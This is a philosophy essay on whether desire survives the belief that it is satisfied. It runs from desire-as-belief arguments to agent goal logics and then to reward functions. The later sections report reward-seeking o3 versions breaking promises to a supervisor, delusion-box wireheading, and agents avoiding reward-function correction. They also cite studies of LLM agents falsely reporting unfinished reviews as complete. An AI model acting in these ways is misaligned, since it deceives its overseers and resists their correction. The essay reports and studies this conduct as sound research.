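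Price's formula suits a desire for news, but someone deciding whether to close the street needs a different number. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that a version of *causal decision theory* may escape Lewis's argument. On this theory, an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent did it, given her present credences about everything the act doesn't affect. In the last column, closing the street would be good in one case out of three, so its causal value is 1/3, which matches the original thesis. This value falls to zero when Sam sees the bollards, because Invariance doesn't hold for causal value.

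Campbell defends the original thesis by arguing that *A*° must be a kind of conditional. Let *H* be the proposition that something good is the case. It would trivially be good if something good were the case, so by the thesis *H* has a desirability of 1 and not-*H* a desirability of 0. Averaging then gives a tautology a desirability of P(*H*). Once an agent learns *A*, she values *A* and the tautology equally, at P(*H* | *A*), and by Invariance she valued *A* that much all along. It follows that

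P(*A*°) = P(*H* | *A*).

If this equation always holds, *A* and *A*° must stay independent, and Campbell accuses Lewis of begging the question by treating them as separate propositions. But Lewis needs to assume only that Mary can tell Sam about *A*° to get the figures in the table.

In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis had also argued that no fixed proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability, except in trivial cases. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and a controversial one, but it would still count against the thesis. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis grants that such an equation has to hold only for credences that somebody could have, but people move from one such set of credences to another by learning.

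### More than two degrees of goodness

So far, the thesis has assumed that things are either good or not good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a counterexample to this version that doesn't depend on Invariance. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. By the thesis, your credence that saving both would be good must be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good. That is impossible, because your credence that saving Ann would be good is already close to 1, and no credence can be higher than 1.

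With six friends in the water, you could be at most one-sixth confident that saving any one of them would be good. The causal version has the same problem, because the act of saving two friends is also about twice as valuable as saving one. The problem arises because both versions use confidence that something is good to represent how good it is.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person wants something to the degree of its *expected* goodness. To find how much you should want Ann to be saved, you take each degree of goodness the world might have, multiply it by its probability given that she is saved, and add up the results. If the world would be equally likely to be good to degree 10 or degree 20 given that she is saved, you should want her to be saved to degree 15. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this, and disagree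 only about what makes a world good.

If the degrees of goodness stay fixed, expected goodness satisfies Invariance for the reason Schwarz gave, and you still desire that Ann be safe after learning that she is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* instead combines Broome's proposal with Jeffrey's neutral point, so that anything you are certain of is only as desirable as a tautology. On this account, if "good to degree *i*" kept a fixed meaning, you would have to expect as much goodness after learning that Ann had drowned as after learning that she was safe.

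The paper's answer is that which worlds count as good to a given degree changes as you learn, just as "100 metres above me" refers to different places as the climber saying it goes up. When you learn that Ann is safe, the worlds in which she is safe get a lower number, but you still rank them above the worlds in which she drowns. With a fixed zero, the numbers don't need to shift, so the shift gives no independent reason to think your desire has ended.

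### Letting the meaning of "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find the same loophole in Lewis's argument for different reasons. Lewis holds the proposition *A*° fixed while the agent's credences change. But on some theories of ethics, what someone means by "*A* is good" depends on her own state of mind. One such theory, which G. E. Moore called "subjectivism", is that someone who calls a prospect good expresses the belief that she approves of it. If her attitudes change as she learns, the proposition can change too, in a way that keeps her desire equal to her credence.

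Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it "too easy". For any degree of desire between 0 and 1, we can probably find *some* proposition the agent believes to that degree, but nothing makes it the proposition that *A* is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that subjectivists have reasons of their own for choosing a particular proposition. They also discuss the familiar objection that, if subjectivism is true, Sam and Mary don't contradict each other when Sam calls the closed street good and Mary denies it, because each is describing only their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike will treat the difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That explains why Sam and Mary would keep talking, but not why Mary would think what Sam said was false.

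A shift in meaning could also block Cross's argument. The mother would keep the belief she had before the results, but it would no longer be the belief that her daughter's health is good. However, her desire would end only if she also lacked the belief that "my daughter's health is good" now expresses. On the subjectivist theory, she would have to stop believing that she approves of her daughter's being well, which hardly anyone does on hearing good news.

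"Good" might instead mean "better than things actually are". Then the mother couldn't believe that her daughter's being well was good once she knew her daughter was well. But she couldn't have believed it while she was in doubt either, because it implies that her daughter is *not* well. The defender needs something closer to "better than I expect". The mother can believe that while she waits, and must give it up once she is certain. This reading makes desires beliefs that end with certainty, but only by measuring desire against what the agent expects, as Jeffrey does. Even when she is certain, the mother can still believe that it is better for her daughter to be well than ill.

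### Judgements that new beliefs can remove

A defender of both claims might deny that the mother must keep her judgement about value after hearing the news, even though the news doesn't contradict it. This reply may still be viable even though expansion by definition removes nothing, because Peter Gärdenfors's theorem about the Ramsey test shows that some judgements can't all be kept when consistent beliefs are added.

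Suppose exactly one of three raffle tickets, red, green and blue, has won. If Sam believes that red or green won, then he would conclude that green won if he learned that green or blue did. So by the Ramsey test he accepts "if green or blue won, green did". If he had instead believed that red or blue won, he would have accepted "if green or blue won, blue did". He then learns that red won, which is consistent with either starting belief. He ends up with the same beliefs about the tickets whichever way he began, so he should accept the same conditionals. If he kept every conditional he had accepted, he would have to accept both, and if he supposed that green or blue won, he would conclude that two tickets had won.

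Sam must therefore lose at least one of the conditionals on learning that red won. The example also relies on *Preservation*, the condition that learning something compatible with one's beliefs removes none of them. Leitgeb (2010) explains in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* that Gärdenfors thought we have to give up either Preservation or the Ramsey test. Leitgeb argues that we can keep both if conditionals don't describe anything and only guide inference. Sam can then lose a conditional without losing any belief about the world.

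Hájek and Pettit, Campbell, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* compare the desire-as-belief thesis with Lewis's results about the *probabilities* of conditionals. The comparison with Gärdenfors's theorem goes beyond theirs, but it suits Cross's argument better because the theorem and the argument are both about full belief and expansion.

The comparison does not give the defender enough support. If judgements about value don't describe anything, they can lapse as Sam's conditional does, but then neither they nor desires are beliefs in the ordinary sense. The theorem also removes the wrong judgements. Sam loses a conditional that begins "if green or blue won", which conflicts with the news that red won. The mother's judgement would be something like "if my daughter is well, that is good", and the news that her daughter is well confirms its first half. She would draw the same conclusion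 whether she supposed that her daughter was well or learned it from the results. If any of her judgements resembles the conditional Sam loses, it is "if my daughter is not well, that is bad". The theorem does not require her to give that up, and if she did, she would have no reason to worry when she heard about the measles.

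## When an agent should drop a goal it believes achieved

When the mother hears about the measles, wanting her daughter to be well isn't enough to make her call the doctor, because she also wants to finish her work and not be a bother. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people settle such conflicts by forming *intentions*, which he thought we can't reduce to beliefs and desires. Someone's desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with everything else he wants to do, and may lose. Once he *intends* to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes he goes. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) gives Richmond Thomason's example of someone who would like a nap but intends to catch a plane. He concludes that he can't have the nap, though he still wants it.

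An intention to play also controls much of what the player does before the game. He has to work out how to get to the court. He turns down plans that would clash with the game, and if he misses his bus, he looks for another way there. People have limited time and attention, so it helps them not to constantly reconsider their decisions.

This is why ending on time matters more for an intention than for a desire. If the player still intended to play this afternoon's game after finishing it, he would keep looking for a court and refusing invitations to dinner. A desire that outlasted the game would do much less harm, because it would be only one consideration among others. So an agent has a practical reason to drop an intention it believes it has carried out, and no equally strong reason to drop the desire behind it.

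### A goal that ends by definition

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned these ideas into a logic, which they offered both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They built intentions out of a simpler state, the *persistent goal*. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* when three things are true:

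1. The agent has the goal that *p* be true *later*, which means that *p* is false now and true at some time in the future.
2. The agent believes that *p* is false.
3. The agent will not give up this goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

An agent that meets the first two conditions has an *achievement goal*. The third condition adds commitment by preventing the agent from giving up early. The other conditions ensure that the agent gives up the goal once it believes *p*, though the third doesn't require this. Suppose a robot has the persistent goal that a door be closed, and comes to believe the door is closed. It no longer believes that the door is open, so it no longer meets the second condition.

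It also fails the first. Cohen and Levesque represent a goal by the possible futures the agent has chosen, and they require the agent to believe that all of these futures are possible. If the robot believes the door is closed now, the door is closed now in every future it has chosen. In none of them is the door open now and closed later, so the robot can't have that as a goal.

The death of desire principle is therefore true of persistent goals, but only because of how Cohen and Levesque defined them. Lauria meant his principle as a claim about a state that people have regardless of how anyone defines it. If desires were persistent goals, his principle would follow, but so would the claim that nobody wants something while unsure whether it is already the case. The mother waiting for test results badly wants her daughter to be well, but she has no persistent goal that her daughter be well,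 because she doesn't believe that her daughter is ill.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent still has *p* as a goal in a more basic sense if *p* is true in all the futures it has chosen. The robot that believes the door is closed meets this condition, but it also does so for everything else it believes. Meeting the condition is therefore no sign that the robot cares whether the door is closed, or that its desire has survived the belief that it is satisfied. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, complain that this forces agents to adopt inevitable facts as goals. An agent that believed the earth would always be round would have its roundness as a goal. Van Rooy's rule based on belief revision had the same fault of treating all of a person's beliefs alike.

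As the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out, the definition also has the awkward consequence that an agent can't intentionally ring an alarm twice in a row. On Cohen and Levesque's account, to intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having just done it in a certain way. After the first ring, the agent believes it has just rung the alarm, so it can't have the goal of having just rung it.

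Creel and colleagues answer that agents should intend actions for the sake of particular outcomes, and that these outcomes differ when an action is repeated. Someone who rings an alarm again means to warn whoever is within earshot by then. A lumberjack strikes a second time to make a deeper cut than the first. Lauria similarly suggested that each mouthful of peanuts causes a new desire. The answer is easier to accept for an artificial agent, whose designer can decide what outcome each goal is for, than for Mary, whose reason for reaching for the bowl can't be settled that way.

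### Other reasons to stop

An agent that gave up a goal only when it believed the goal was achieved or impossible would waste a lot of effort. Suppose the robot is closing the door to keep a dog in, and the owner takes the dog home. The door is still open and the robot can still close it, but it no longer has a reason to.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, add a reason, *q*, to the definition. The agent keeps the goal that *p* until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false. They call an agent without such a reason "fanatically" committed. Usually *q* is that the agent has some further goal, such as keeping the dog in, so goals form chains in which each depends on the one above. If the agent finds that a goal higher in the chain has been achieved some other way, it can drop the goals below it.

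Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, and describe three policies for keeping one:

- A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent does the same, but also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved it, or until the intended result is no longer among its goals.

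If someone bricks up the doorway, the blind robot keeps trying to close the door, while the single-minded robot stops. If the owner takes the dog home, the single-minded robot still closes the door. The open-minded robot doesn't, provided a closed door is no longer one of its goals.

Under all three policies, the agent may drop an intention once it believes it has succeeded. The formal rules don't require it to do so immediately, because they set only how long the intention must last. Rao and Georgeff have a separate rule that an agent must eventually give up every intention, so that it can't put things off forever.

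From these rules they prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to *believe* that it has achieved what it intended. To prove that it will actually achieve this, they must also assume that its beliefs are true. They admit that these results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally, which limits their usefulness. For example, a robot that intends to close a door would satisfy the rule of blind commitment if its sensor jammed and read "closed", even if it never touched the door.

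Lauria's restriction about Los Angeles also applies to the design of agents. An agent may drop the goal that *p* when it believes that *p* is the case, but not merely when it believes that *p* will be. Drew McDermott raised what people now call the "Little Nell" problem, in which a hero plans to rescue Nell from the railway tracks. He is confident that his plan will work, so he concludes that Nell will be safe, sees no need to rescue her, and drops the plan. Similarly, Sam's certainty that he would collect his hamper seemed to remove his reason to collect it. Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by making the agent's confidence conditional. The hero believes that he will save Nell *if* he does what he intends and keeps track of what he is doing, and that he may fail otherwise.

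When two agents share a goal, dropping it privately can cause trouble. Levesque and colleagues imagine one driver leading another until the second knows his way home. On the way, the second driver recognises a street and realises he can manage alone. If he just turns off, the leader won't know whether he has found his way or broken down. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition of joint commitment, the second driver drops the original goal but becomes committed to making sure they both know he has achieved it, for example by signalling.

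This new commitment is a successor goal with its own object. Unlike many of the successor desires that defenders of Lauria's principle propose, it follows from a rule that anyone can check in advance. But it doesn't require the drivers to preserve what they achieved. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues say that, strictly, the aim is for both to believe that *p had been* true, in case *p* becomes false again. If the second driver signalled and then forgot the way, he would still have done everything the joint commitment required.

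### The robot and the door

An agent with a *maintenance goal* that *p* tries to keep *p* true, so believing that *p* is true gives it no reason to drop the goal. The agent keeps the goal even while doing nothing about it, and acts when it believes that *p* has become false or predicts that it will.

Suppose that at three o'clock someone tells a robot that the door should be closed. The instruction doesn't say whether the robot should close the door once or keep it closed, so the designer has to decide how the robot will interpret such instructions. The table shows both interpretations, assuming that the robot can reach the door and gets no further instructions.

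| What happens | Achievement goal: get the door closed | Maintenance goal: keep the door closed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sees that the door is open | It pushes the door shut | It pushes the door shut |
| The door closes, and the robot believes that it is closed | The goal ends | The goal stays in force, with nothing to do |
| Or: the latch slips and the door stays ajar, but the robot believes that it is closed | The goal ends, though the door is open | The goal stays in force, but the robot does nothing |
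| The robot later notices that the door is ajar | It does nothing | It pushes the door shut |
| Or: the door did close, but the wind opens it at half past four and the robot notices | It does nothing | It pushes the door shut again |

While the robot wrongly believes that the door is closed, it leaves the door ajar under either goal. A maintenance goal could lead it to check the door now and then, though a robot that is never quite certain may keep checking forever. If the robot discovers that the door is open, a maintenance goal will make it close the door, but it will already have dropped an achievement goal and so no longer have that reason to act.

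Creel and colleagues show that in their version of the theory, an agent whose attempt fails keeps its commitment as long as it sees the failure and still thinks success is possible. If the robot had noticed the latch slip, it would have tried again under either goal. But it loses the achievement goal for good once it believes the door is closed, even if that belief is false and lasts only a moment.

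The two goals can also lead to different behavior when high winds are forecast. A robot with a maintenance goal can wedge the door at four, while the door is still closed. An achievement goal that the door be closed can't lead to this, because an agent can have that goal only while it believes the door is open. The robot could acquire a different achievement goal, that there be a wedge under the door, but it would need a reason to want a wedge there.

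If the wind later blows the door open, nothing in the definition of an achievement goal makes the robot readopt the goal of closing it. Someone could repeat the instruction, or the robot could derive the goal again from a higher one. Suppose it closed the door to keep the room warm. When the door blows open, the robot predicts that the room will get cold and works out again that it should close the door. But that works only if the robot still has the goal of keeping the room warm. If the higher goal was to get the room *up* to twenty degrees, and the robot believes it did so at four o'clock, that goal has ended too. However long the chain of reasons is, either someone outside restores the goal or the chain includes a state that doesn't end when the robot believes it is satisfied.

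### Could one long goal do the same work?

A maintenance goal might be only an achievement goal whose object covers a longer period. The robot could have the goal that the door stay closed from five past three until six. Before six, it can't believe that it has achieved this, so it would keep the goal until then. Pineda-Oliva explained the desire for a long and healthy life this way.

But this long goal fails just when the robot needs it. Once the wind opens the door at half past four, the goal of keeping it closed without a break until six becomes impossible. The robot realises this and, by Cohen and Levesque's definition, drops the goal, so the door stays open for the rest of the afternoon.

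Some appeals to successor desires face a problem. Suppose a defender of Lauria's principle says that the mother, once she knows that her daughter is well, wants her to stay well all year. In March the girl catches flu. If the mother wanted an unbroken year of health, she can no longer get it, and she should feel as people do about a streak that has already been broken. Instead she wants her daughter to be well again by the weekend.

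The defender can break the long desire into many short ones. Perhaps the mother has a separate desire for each day, and the flu frustrates only a few of them. A robot with a separate goal for each minute would likewise fail to achieve its goals for the minutes when the door was open, but would still close it for the others. This version predicts the right behaviour. But a designer who wanted that behaviour wouldn't give the robot a goal for every minute until six. It is much simpler to store one rule, that the robot should close the door whenever it believes the door is open or about to open, and generate goals from it as needed. It would be surprising if the mother worked from a list of daily desires, particularly since she has never thought about most of those days.

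### Which of these is a desire?

Sam's desire to see Niagara Falls looks like an achievement goal, and the parent's desire for her daughter's health looks like a maintenance goal. If desires simply came in these two kinds, Lauria would be right about Sam's desire but wrong about the parent's. The same would be true of the argument that a person can't do anything about what is already the case.

The parent's case suggests that this isn't quite right. While her daughter is ill, her goal is to get her well, and once the girl is well, her goal is to keep her well. Her goal changes from one type to the other when her beliefs change, but nothing suggests that she has begun to care about something new. It is simpler to say that she has wanted the same thing throughout, and that this desire produces whichever goal suits her circumstances.

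Even Sam fits this description for a while. His desire leads him to the railing, and if a tall man then steps in front of him, he moves to where he can see. Lauria would attribute this move to a successor desire. But if one desire gave Sam first a goal to achieve and then a goal to maintain, he doesn't need to form a new attitude to the view each time his circumstances change.

Rao and Georgeff also give a reason not to identify desires with goals of either type. A person's desires can conflict. Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. They describe goals as desires that the agent has *chosen*. The man who intends to catch a plane still wants a nap, though he hasn't chosen it as a goal. If a desire can exist before the agent chooses it as a goal, it could also exist after the goal has ended. Their logic leaves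 open whether it does, because it has symbols for belief, goal and intention but none for desire.

If desires survive as sources of goals, something else has to end them, or agents will go on maintaining things long after it makes sense. Suppose a robot has the goal of keeping a door closed, with no reason attached to the goal, and Mary props the door open to carry in a sofa. The robot will try to close the door on her. An agent usually drops an achievement goal when it believes the goal is achieved, before such trouble starts. A maintenance goal doesn't end this way, so ending it depends far more on the reason *q* that Levesque and colleagues added. Rao and Georgeff's rule that an agent eventually gives up every intention would also end the robot's goal, but for no reason connected with the door or the sofa. They note that their rule applies to intentions to maintain something, and say that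 it could be restricted to intentions to act.

A designer should normally let a robot drop a one-off task when it believes it has finished, and let it stop maintaining a condition only when the reason for maintaining it lapses. This advice concerns the agent's purpose and assumes no view about what people want. It also gives the survival view less support when the desire is about a finished event. The gambler has nothing to achieve or maintain, whichever way he believes the coin landed. A robot would gain nothing from keeping a goal about a coin that has already landed, so anyone who thinks the gambler still wants heads has to appeal to something other than achieving or maintaining a goal, such as what he values or how the news would make him feel.

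## Reward functions that depend on facts the agent cannot verify

Someone wrote down the robot's goal of keeping the door closed, but many artificial agents instead have a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state, observation or belief. Their designers use training or planning to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The function may not show what the agent desires or how strongly.

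This reading works fairly well for an agent that plans. Suppose a program that runs the pipes in a factory predicts the results of each available action, adds up the rewards, and picks the action with the highest expected total. Its reward function and credences together determine which action it takes, much as desirabilities and credences do in Jeffrey's theory.

The reading works less well for a system that learned its behaviour in training. The designers score the system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the finished system need not represent the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right instead. If that agent wanted anything, it was neither the coin nor the reward. Even Schroeder's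 theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, is hard to apply here, because the developer's program computes the reward and may stop doing so once training ends.

Whether a trained system pursues reward is therefore an empirical question. Højmark and his colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

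A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The later model's behaviour therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. It may have pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the experiment does not show which.

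### A valve, a gauge and a belief

It is easier to see what a reward function can do to an agent's behaviour if we start with the planning program. Suppose the factory's owner wants a valve closed. She could write the reward function in any of these ways:

| The program gets | Ways to get more |
|---|---|
| 100 units if the valve is closed | Close the valve |
| 100 units if a gauge reads "closed" | Close the valve, or change what the gauge reads |
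| 100 units times its credence that the valve is closed | Close the valve, or change what it believes |

While the gauge works and the program's beliefs follow the evidence, the owner may see no difference between rewarding the program when the valve is closed, when the gauge reads "closed", and when the program believes the valve is closed. The first is harder to build than it looks, because any reward signal that reaches the program has to come from a measurement, which can be wrong. To reward the fact itself, the owner has to make the program predict, using its own model of the factory, whether each plan will leave the valve closed, and value the plan accordingly.

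### How long to keep checking

Suppose she succeeds, and the program now has a credence of 0.99 that the valve is closed. An inspection costs 0.2 units. If the valve is open, the inspection finds and repairs it 90 per cent of the time, and it never mistakes a closed valve for an open one. The program then reasons as follows:

1. The chance that the valve is open *and* the inspection will repair it is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
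2. A repair gains 100 units, so the inspection is worth 0.9. That is more than it costs, and the program inspects.
3. The inspection finds nothing wrong. By conditionalisation, the program's credence that the valve is closed rises to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.001), or about 0.999.
4. A second inspection is now worth about 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09. That is less than it costs, so the program stops.

The program stops checking while it is still uncertain that the valve is closed, because the remaining doubt is too small to justify another inspection. Throughout, it ranks a closed valve 100 units above an open one, which is the constant gap between *A* and not-*A*. By Jeffrey's measure, the desirability of the valve's being closed falls from 1 unit to about 0.1. Each inspection is worth nine tenths of the desirability at that point, because it catches nine open valves in ten. Jeffrey's measure therefore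 predicts when the program will stop checking, while the gap explains why it would start again if a loud bang in the pipes gave it new doubts.

If inspections were free, the program would never stop. Each clean result cuts its doubt by roughly a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001, but never to zero, so another inspection always has some small value. Unlike someone with a full belief, an agent that has only credences, always below 1, never treats the matter as settled.

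The program keeps inspecting because faults it finds can be repaired, not because it values certainty. If an inspection could find an open valve but nobody could repair it, the valve would stay open and the inspection would be worth nothing to the program. The figures also assume that each inspection's chance of missing a fault is independent of the others. If the first inspection missed a crack because the casing hides it, a second of the same kind will miss it too, and the program should look for another kind of check.

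### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an agent like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. In the version given in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, the agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always values trying to become more certain that there are ten over stopping. A very capable agent might therefore keep counting them and building better counting equipment until it had taken over resources that people need. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome *infrastructure profusion*.

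The argument is sound for the agent it describes, which is like the valve program with free inspections. But besides an agent that is never certain, it requires that a further check might lead to a paperclip that would otherwise be missing, and that nothing else the agent values can compete with checking. The last condition matters most. A person who has counted ten paperclips stops because she has other things to do, even if she would admit to a one-in-a-million chance that she has miscounted.

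An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each inspection. With a penalty of 0.2 units, the valve program stops once it puts the probability that the valve is open below about 0.0022. The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right. If a closed valve were worth 100,000 units instead of 100, the program would make four inspections instead of one, since each clean result makes the next inspection only a tenth as valuable. But the number of inspections also depends heavily on how reliable they are. If each caught only 1 per cent of open valves, the program would inspect about 390 times before stopping when a closed valve was worth 100,000 units. The penalty also has to reflect the losses that people care about. If it counts the program's electricity use but not lost production, the program may shut down the whole factory for every inspection.

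A time limit can remove the incentive to keep checking. If the reward depends on whether the valve is closed at noon, nothing the program does after noon can affect it, so the program has no reason to check again even though it is still unsure. But a capable agent could do a great deal before noon, and a deadline doesn't help an owner who wants the valve to *stay* closed. That is a maintenance goal, and the agent becomes unsure about it again as time passes. An instruction to act "as soon as possible" sets no time limit, because if a paperclip is missing the agent can still make it later.

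The owner could also tell the program to stop checking once its credence reaches some threshold. This ends the checking, but she has to choose the threshold well. With a threshold of 0.98, the program would skip the first inspection, even though that inspection was worth 0.9 units and used up only 0.2. A threshold also doesn't protect against an overconfident agent, which will reach it too soon.

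It would be worse to *reward* the program for reaching a threshold. Suppose it gets 100 units if its credence is at least 0.995, and nothing otherwise. At a credence of 0.99, it would give up some units for an inspection that only looks at the valve and repairs nothing. The inspection has a 99.1 per cent chance of a clean result, which would raise the program's credence to 0.999, so it increases the expected reward from 0 to 99.1 units without making the valve any more likely to be closed. Once its credence reached the threshold, the program would have a reason to avoid further inspections, since they could lose it the reward but not increase it.

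### Changing the sign or the belief

A reward that rises in proportion to credence does not have this fault, as long as only evidence can change the program's beliefs. Before an inspection that doesn't change the valve, the program assigns probability 0.991 to a clean result, which would raise its credence to about 0.999. Otherwise it would learn that the valve is open, and its credence would fall to 0. Its expected credence afterward is 0.99, the same as its credence now. Since it can't expect to raise its credence by looking, it has to act on the valve to increase its expected reward. Rewarding the belief and rewarding the fact favor different actions only if the program can also change its beliefs by means other than evidence.

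Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do if they had a *delusion box*, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. An agent whose reward is part of its observations can use the box to give itself the highest reward at every step.

They compare the expected value of using the box with that of leaving it alone. Let *P* be the agent's credence that its environment contains such a box, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects in that environment if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most (*P* × *r*) + (1 − *P*), which assumes that the agent gets the full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once *P* exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *r*).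 An agent with an *r* of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one, while an agent with an *r* of 0.9 may not use it until it is about 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal but judges only from its observations whether it has reached that goal, and the other tries to predict its next observation. A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would not use the box consistently, because it learns most from observations it did not expect and the box can return only what the agent has programmed.

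An agent that uses the box for reward need not be deceived. As Ring and Orseau point out, it can change its reward and still receive all its other sensory information about the world. A program rewarded for the gauge reading could know that the valve was open. If it wants anything, it wants the reading, and it correctly believes it has that. The owner misdescribed its goal, just as "a fish" misdescribed what Fiona wanted.

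Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. Although it gets the highest reward at every moment, it still has a reason to act, which is to protect the arrangement that provides the reward.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to avoid the delusion box by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he would avoid delusions that would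 stop him from knowing how they are.

Hibbard showed by examples, rather than by a general proof, that agents built like this do not delude themselves. He also pointed out that because the agent has to learn its model, nobody knows at the start what form the model will take. The designer can only describe the things that matter, such as valves or people, and the agent fails if the description matches nothing in the model it learns.

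Utility computed over a model differs from a reward for belief, though both depend on the agent's credences, because the agent judges its plans by its present beliefs and not by the beliefs it would have afterwards. Suppose the valve program could set its credence that the valve is closed to 1. If it judged this plan by the credence it would have afterwards, the plan would be worth 100 units, more than the inspection, which is worth 99.9 − 0.2 = 99.7. If it judges by its present model, the plan leaves the valve as likely to be closed as before and is worth only 99, so the program inspects.

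*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out when remedies of this kind succeed. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. An example of input tampering is a car that stops driving because a faulty GPS receiver makes it appear to have arrived.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first with a simple grid on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user can correct it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would change the function to reward both, then collect both. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that judges future events by its current reward function. If this agent takes into account how a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect its current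 function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on its current function, it neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

One approach to tampering with the reward function's input builds on Hibbard's idea by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. If the agent plans as though it would keep its present way of forming beliefs, it gains nothing by changing how it forms them. But the reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must contain enough information to show whether the task is done. These results concern what an agent has a reason to do, and they leave open whether the reward function rewards the right thing.

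### Unfinished work reported as finished

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that current agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. Evidence since then comes mainly from language-model agents, which open files, run code and then write a report. Someone reading the report is in much the same position as the owner with her gauge, since she wants the work done and sees a sign that it has been.

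Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payments service before its release. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent received at least one line found only in that file. A language model then classified the reports from the incomplete reviews.

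| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed at least one file and admitted that its review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed at least one file and did not disclose this | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed at least one file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading, ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. A claim of completeness is also weak evidence. Even if every agent that touched all the files had said so, 366 claims would have been true and 409 false. A reader who began with a credence of 0.32 that the agent had touched every file could therefore raise it to at most 0.47 after reading such a claim.

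Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Requiring the agents to share the work with subordinate agents made complete reviews more common, but between 83 and 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader, depending on the model. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to all work by such agents.

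Agents in other tests also reported success when they had failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the state of the databases they were working on. On one set of tasks involving personal apps, agents that gave an explicit signal of completion claimed success in 75.8 per cent of the cases where they had failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but had put them on a different branch from the one the pull request tracked. In 56 of the claims studied there, an agent treated an intermediate result, such as a limited test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

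A false report does not establish that the agent believed it. The agent may have stopped because it wrongly believed the task was finished, like the robot whose latch slipped. Or its training may have led it to pursue something other than finishing the task. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the agent already had a record of which files it had opened, so it could have checked its report.

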